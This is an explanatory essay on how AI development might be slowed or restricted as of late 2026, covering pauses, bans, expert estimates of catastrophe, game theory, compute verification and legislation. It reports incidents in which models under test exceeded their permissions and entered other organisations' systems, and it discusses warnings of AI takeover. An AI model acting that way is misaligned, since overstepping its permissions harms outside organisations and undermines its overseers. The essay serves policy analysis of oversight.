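OpenAI combined the two mildest measures when it began to release GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. It had classed Astra as its first model to reach the "critical" level of cyber ability in its safety framework. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get the full abilities. If those testers work on defence, they can fix vulnerabilities before attackers have an equally capable model.

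A model that refuses a request may still be able to carry it out. Developers mostly produce refusals through extra training or filters, and someone who stole the model might be able to remove both. Refusing customers' requests also does not limit what a model does inside the company. This mattered in 2026, when several restrictions followed incidents in which models under test or in training exceeded their permissions and, in some cases, entered other organisations' systems.

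Some companies have reportedly gone further and held back releases. In late September, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably kept to its authorised tasks in internal tests. Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, says in TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence* that his company delayed its Muse model for months.

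Delaying a release gives the developer time to find and fix faults before millions of people use the model. During the delay, the developer can still run the model internally, perhaps to help build the next one. A rule that covered only releases would therefore have done little to prevent the 2026 incidents, which began inside the companies.

### Pausing training

In March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, the non-profit Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The signatories wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and wanted governments to impose one if developers didn't agree quickly. No leading developer stopped. Elon Musk, who had signed the letter, launched an AI company, xAI, that July.

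Later in 2023, more than 350 researchers and executives signed a statement that called for making the risk of extinction from AI a global priority and compared it with pandemics and nuclear war. The signers included Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, according to The Korea Times. The statement didn't commit anyone to a particular restriction.

Anthropic's 2023 policy promised a pause if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities, but the company dropped that pledge in February 2026. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This is understandable, since a company that stops alone may give the lead to a less careful competitor. But such a policy is least likely to produce a pause in a close race, because no company then has a significant lead.

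People also began to talk about "pacing" instead of pausing. A public letter in July 2026 was titled "Pacing the Frontier", and in August OpenAI published *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. OpenAI said it was strengthening its safeguards because of a July incident involving its models and early evidence that its Astra model might reach the critical level. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, described a pause in frontier training and a shift of resources towards safety. According to Axios, OpenAI had stopped one late stage of training for two weeks. It also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic said on 31 August that it had suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks.

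Amodei published his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier" on 12 September. The Korea Times reported his warning that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six months to a year unless companies took more time to work on safeguards. Amodei proposed putting independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of development across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed to admitting evaluators without waiting for other companies, and Altman promised to match it. Evaluators don't slow a company down, so it can admit them without falling behind, but they could help establish whether a promised slowdown was happening.

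OpenAI paused again later that month, this time stopping most training and internal use of its most capable models. ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the company resumed on 1 October, after testing and repairing its defences.

OpenAI's two pauses lasted about 25 days in total, compared with the six months the 2023 letter had asked for. OpenAI paused to fix particular weaknesses, while the letter's signatories wanted every developer to stop so that safety research and regulation could catch up.

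### Advice without action

In 2025, Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, and his colleagues proposed that developers build a "Scientist AI" that would have no goals of its own and take no actions in the world. One part would produce possible explanations of the available data, and another would use them to answer questions with probabilities. The system could help scientists choose experiments. It could also estimate the chance that an AI agent's next action would cause harm, and block the action if that chance was too high.

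A system without goals has no reason to seek power, but people with bad aims could still use its answers. Someone could also turn it into an agent quite easily, by writing a short program that repeatedly queries it for the action most likely to achieve a goal and then carries out that action.

An AI system that only gives advice can also steer people, since the systems that out-persuaded elite debaters used only text. Bengio's design would reduce this danger by training the system to describe the world rather than to please or persuade people. But customers want agents that finish their work, so developers would have a commercial reason to build agents instead.

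### Prohibiting superintelligence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that people could build it safely and controllably and the public strongly supported building it. The signatories included Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose research helped make modern AI possible.

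In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a similar ban in Congress (Roll Call, *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*, 2026). Common Dreams reports that their bill would also pause advanced AI development until federal safety rules are in place, and create a Cabinet-level agency to oversee the technology.

A ban on superintelligence needs a test that officials can apply before anyone builds it. But nobody can measure superintelligence until it exists, so officials would have to regulate something they can measure earlier, such as the computing power used in training or the results of tests on weaker models. If they set the limit too low, they would block useful systems, and if they set it too high, they might notice superintelligence too late.

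Some leaders of AI companies now support some kind of limit. On 22 November 2026, Wang wrote that he found it hard to imagine humanity keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than people in every field. He rejected the view that superintelligence is inevitable and urged the industry to leave its "default path". Will Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, replied that Wang hadn't said that Meta would slow down or that governments should force it to. Fithian wanted developers to stop training new frontier models immediately and the United States to negotiate an international agreement with China.

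### How likely experts think a catastrophe is

The table gives several experts' numerical estimates of the danger. The figures come from La Nouvelle Tribune (2026) for Hinton, AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) for Amodei, and CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says* for Evan Hubinger of Anthropic and Max Tegmark of MIT. NDTV Profit (2026) gives the estimate of Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher on the OpenAI Foundation's board, appears twice. His September figures come from Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026), and his later one from the Toronto lectures published as Christiano (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*.

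| Expert | Date | Estimate | Period or condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton | December 2024 | 10–20% chance of human extinction | Within 30 years |
| Amodei | 2025 | 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" | No period given |
| Hubinger | September 2026 | More than 10% chance that AI kills everyone | Within a decade |
| Tegmark | September 2026 | Well above 50% chance that people lose control | In the next few decades, if nothing restrains the race |
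| Christiano | September 2026 | 4% and 15% chance of a catastrophic loss of control | Within one year and three years |
| Christiano | November 2026 | Roughly a coin flip that AI takes over | If developers build AI as quickly and easily as they can |
| Turner | 2026 | About a one-in-three chance of extinction or a derailed civilisation | No period given |

All of these estimates are subjective judgements. Turner called his intuitive, and Christiano told his audience that no model or set of comparable past events could supply a number. The estimates also can't be averaged, because they concern different outcomes over different periods. Tegmark's and Christiano's highest figures are for a future without restraint, which neither of them necessarily expects.

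Christiano's September figures imply that he expected the danger to grow. A steady risk of 4% a year would come to 1 − 0.96³, or about 11.5%, over three years. To reach 15%, the risk would have to average about 6% a year in the second and third years.

By November he was more worried. He told his Toronto audience that there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years and some risk within six to 12 months. He now saw about a two-thirds chance of a sustained acceleration in AI progress, up from one-half two months earlier, though he said the data deserved little confidence. One of his reasons was AI's progress on a set of freelance jobs that take people about ten hours each. AI systems now completed about 40% of them acceptably, up from fewer than 2% a year before. Hinton, who introduced the lectures, called it terrifying that this might happen within 18 months and said he would tell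 a group of government leaders.

Others think the danger is overstated or lies elsewhere. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute told CBS News in September that current systems were nowhere near matching people's general abilities. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution thought doing so would take years, if not decades. The physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein wrote in November that there was no risk of superintelligence arriving and that the real danger was the people who control the technology.

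Mitchell's view of present systems is compatible with Christiano's fears about 2029, so they may disagree mainly about how fast AI will improve. The published numbers probably overrepresent worried experts, since people who think the danger is negligible rarely go into AI safety or give lectures about it. According to Infobae, Gizmodo pointed out that urgency also helps some safety organisations raise money, but thought it cynical to treat that as the whole explanation. A list of alarming figures therefore can't replace a survey, though none of this shows that the estimates are too high.

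### Why developers keep going

If so many developers see a danger, why don't they all slow down? Suppose two equally advanced companies, Alder and Birch, can each slow down or continue. The table shows invented values for each outcome, with Alder's first. Higher numbers are better.

| | Birch slows down | Birch continues |
|---|---|---|
| Alder slows down | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Alder continues | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

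Both companies prefer slowing down together to racing. But if Birch slows down, Alder gets 4 by continuing and 3 by slowing down. If Birch continues, Alder gets 1 by continuing and 0 by slowing down. Alder therefore does better by continuing in either case, and the same is true of Birch. They race and get 1 each, even though both understand the danger. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

An agreement with inspections and penalties can change the result. Let *d* be the chance that inspectors catch a company that continues, and *F* the penalty it then pays. Continuing gains a company 1 in either column, so both will slow down if

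*d* × *F* > 1

With a 50% chance of detection and a penalty of 3, continuing costs 1.5 on average:

| | Birch slows down | Birch continues |
|---|---|---|
| Alder slows down | 3, 3 | 0, 2.5 |
| Alder continues | 2.5, 0 | −0.5, −0.5 |

Each company now does better by slowing down, whatever the other does. The agreement works even though the inspectors miss half of all cheating. If they missed three-quarters of it, the average penalty for cheating would fall to 0.75 and the race would resume.

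Inspections can help even when nobody can impose a penalty, as is often the case between countries. If Birch discovers that Alder is cheating, it can start racing again too. Suppose it finds out after a share *s* of the agreed period. Alder then gets

4*s* + 1(1 − *s*) = 1 + 3*s*

This is less than 3 whenever *s* is below two-thirds, so cheating is worse than slowing down if Birch would notice within the first two-thirds of the period. But each company still needs to believe that the other will slow down in the first place. Detection must be quicker when continuing alone is worth more. If it were worth 10 instead of 4, Birch would have to notice within the first two-ninths of the period. AI that speeds up AI research could raise that value, because it might turn a short lead into a long one.

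The values also depend on how dangerous a company thinks AI is. Suppose Alder's 4 is 5 for being ahead, minus 1 for a 1% chance of a catastrophe that it values at −100. If Alder raised its estimate to 3%, continuing alone would be worth only 2, and it would rather slow down alongside Birch. If it thought a catastrophe was impossible, it might see no point in either company slowing down. Disagreements about the probability of a catastrophe can therefore prevent an agreement even when inspection would be easy.

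### What outsiders can check

Outsiders can check some things quite easily, such as whether a company has released a model or hired an auditor. Large data centres are hard to hide because they need many specialised chips and a lot of electricity. Suppose training a leading model takes 100,000 chips 100 days, or ten million chip-days. A developer that hid 5,000 chips would need 2,000 days, or about five and a half years, to do the same work. Splitting the chips among many small sites wouldn't reduce the number it needed.

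Better methods weaken this protection. If researchers halved the required computing power every year, then after three years the hidden chips could train the same model in 250 days. A fixed limit on computing power would therefore become less effective. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk based on work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes a treaty that would restrict AI research as well as large training runs. An international body would monitor compliance, and possible punishments range from sanctions to destroying infrastructure.

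The talk acknowledges that inspectors would find it much harder to tell what a computer is being used for. The same chips can answer customers' questions or train a new model. Wang says Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, has called on AI companies to use most of their computing power to serve people and customers instead of having AI improve itself. Outsiders could not confirm that a company was doing this just by counting its chips.

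Evaluators inside a company can learn more, but this helps outsiders only if the evaluators can report what they find. Christiano said that three researchers from METR, an organisation that tests AI models, spent weeks examining private data at Anthropic and reached a conclusion similar to his about accelerating progress, but couldn't publish the results. In October, METR and Redwood Research reported weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) says OpenAI claimed to have fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but that the two organisations had not verified the fixes. Rivals deciding whether to slow down need to see the evidence themselves or have it checked by an inspector they trust.

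### Laws and talks by December 2026

The companies' main joint commitment is the accord that Donald Trump and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed at the White House in September. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The government's new Super Intelligence Force began work in October and told AI companies to report incidents, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

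CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists the deadlines that officials and the companies set on 3 December. Each company agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December and to have minimum internal controls in place by 31 January 2027. A board committee at each company should also meet by the January deadline to review compliance. None of these steps limits what a company may train or release.

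Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare three bills that would create a regulator with the power to block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a release, which they say would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. The FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside companies to test models before any use, including internal use. It would also let the regulator limit how fast abilities grow or how much goes into developing them.

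Most of the SAFE measures would start only after 18 months. In that time, the length of task that agents can handle would grow about sixfold, even at the older pace given in the *International AI Safety Report*, a doubling every seven months.

The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down a system. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports penalties of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. If continuing alone were worth $10 billion to a company, the maximum penalty would take 500 days to cancel the gain, so the power to shut the system down matters more than the fine. The bill covers only systems that companies offer to others and excludes incidents during structured testing, so it probably would not have covered the July incident that came to light two days before its sponsors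 introduced it.

According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. They would need four Republican senators to overcome a filibuster. To override a Trump veto if everyone voted, they would need 11 Republican senators and up to 31 House Republicans. Public opinion may help them, since 64% of Americans in a September poll cited by AP thought AI was developing too fast, but the poll didn't measure support for any particular restriction.

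Talks between the United States and China have produced less. CBS News reported in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) that the two governments agreed in September to set up a channel for urgent communication about AI incidents. They also agreed to a wider dialogue, which was to meet by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). When Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November, their officials had not yet settled the channel's details, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA*. Xi called for cooperation to keep AI under human control, while Trump said the United States would not allow "globalist regulation" of AI.

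The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. The agreement wouldn't slow the development of AI, and Bessent said that competition would continue.

### What restrictions could cost

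The most common objection is that if American companies slow down, Chinese ones will overtake them. Bessent argues that America's technological lead is its best defence against dangerous Chinese models, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Tristan Harris of the Center for Humane Technology explains that Anthropic has made a similar point about slowing down alone. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports that Christiano also sees risks in not using powerful AI while others do.

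This is a good argument against a long pause by one country, but a weaker one against a short pause or a joint slowdown. Bessent also said that China was probably many years behind in chips. If so, the United States could probably delay for a few months without losing its lead, although China's models may be closer to America's than its chips are. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, discusses enforcing a joint slowdown through "mutually assured compute destruction", in which each side could destroy the other's computing power. That might deter cheating, but a false accusation could be very dangerous.

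Slowing down also delays benefits, such as new medicines and better weather forecasts. Suppose these would be worth the same amount every year for *T* years, and that a delay of *y* years would reduce the chance of losing them all by *r*. Roughly speaking, the delay is worthwhile if

*r* × *T* > *y*

If *T* is 100, a one-year delay has to reduce the chance of disaster by more than one percentage point to be worthwhile. Someone who accepts Turner's estimate may find that easy to believe, while someone who agrees with Prescod-Weinstein will see only the benefits lost by waiting. The calculation also adds up everyone's benefits, and a patient who would die during the delay has little reason to accept it. To preserve more of the benefits, Turner would use licences and monitoring of computing power to slow only the largest training runs, leaving smaller companies free to develop practical uses.

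Restrictions may also concentrate power. If only approved organisations can use the strongest models, they gain an advantage, and costly licensing rules could protect large companies from new competitors. In SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* (2026), Altman says he fears that a few companies or people will end up controlling AI. But an unrestricted race could have the same result. Kokotajlo warns that even if a company managed to control superintelligent systems, a tiny handful of people would command them.

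A restriction's effect on the distribution of power depends on whom it binds. A ban that covers only public releases leaves a company's own staff as the sole users of its best model. Testing models before internal use, as the SAFE draft proposes, would limit the company too, but it would give more power to the officials who decide whether a model passes. If their evaluators can't publish their findings, the public would have to trust what the officials say about a model, as it now has to trust what the companies say.
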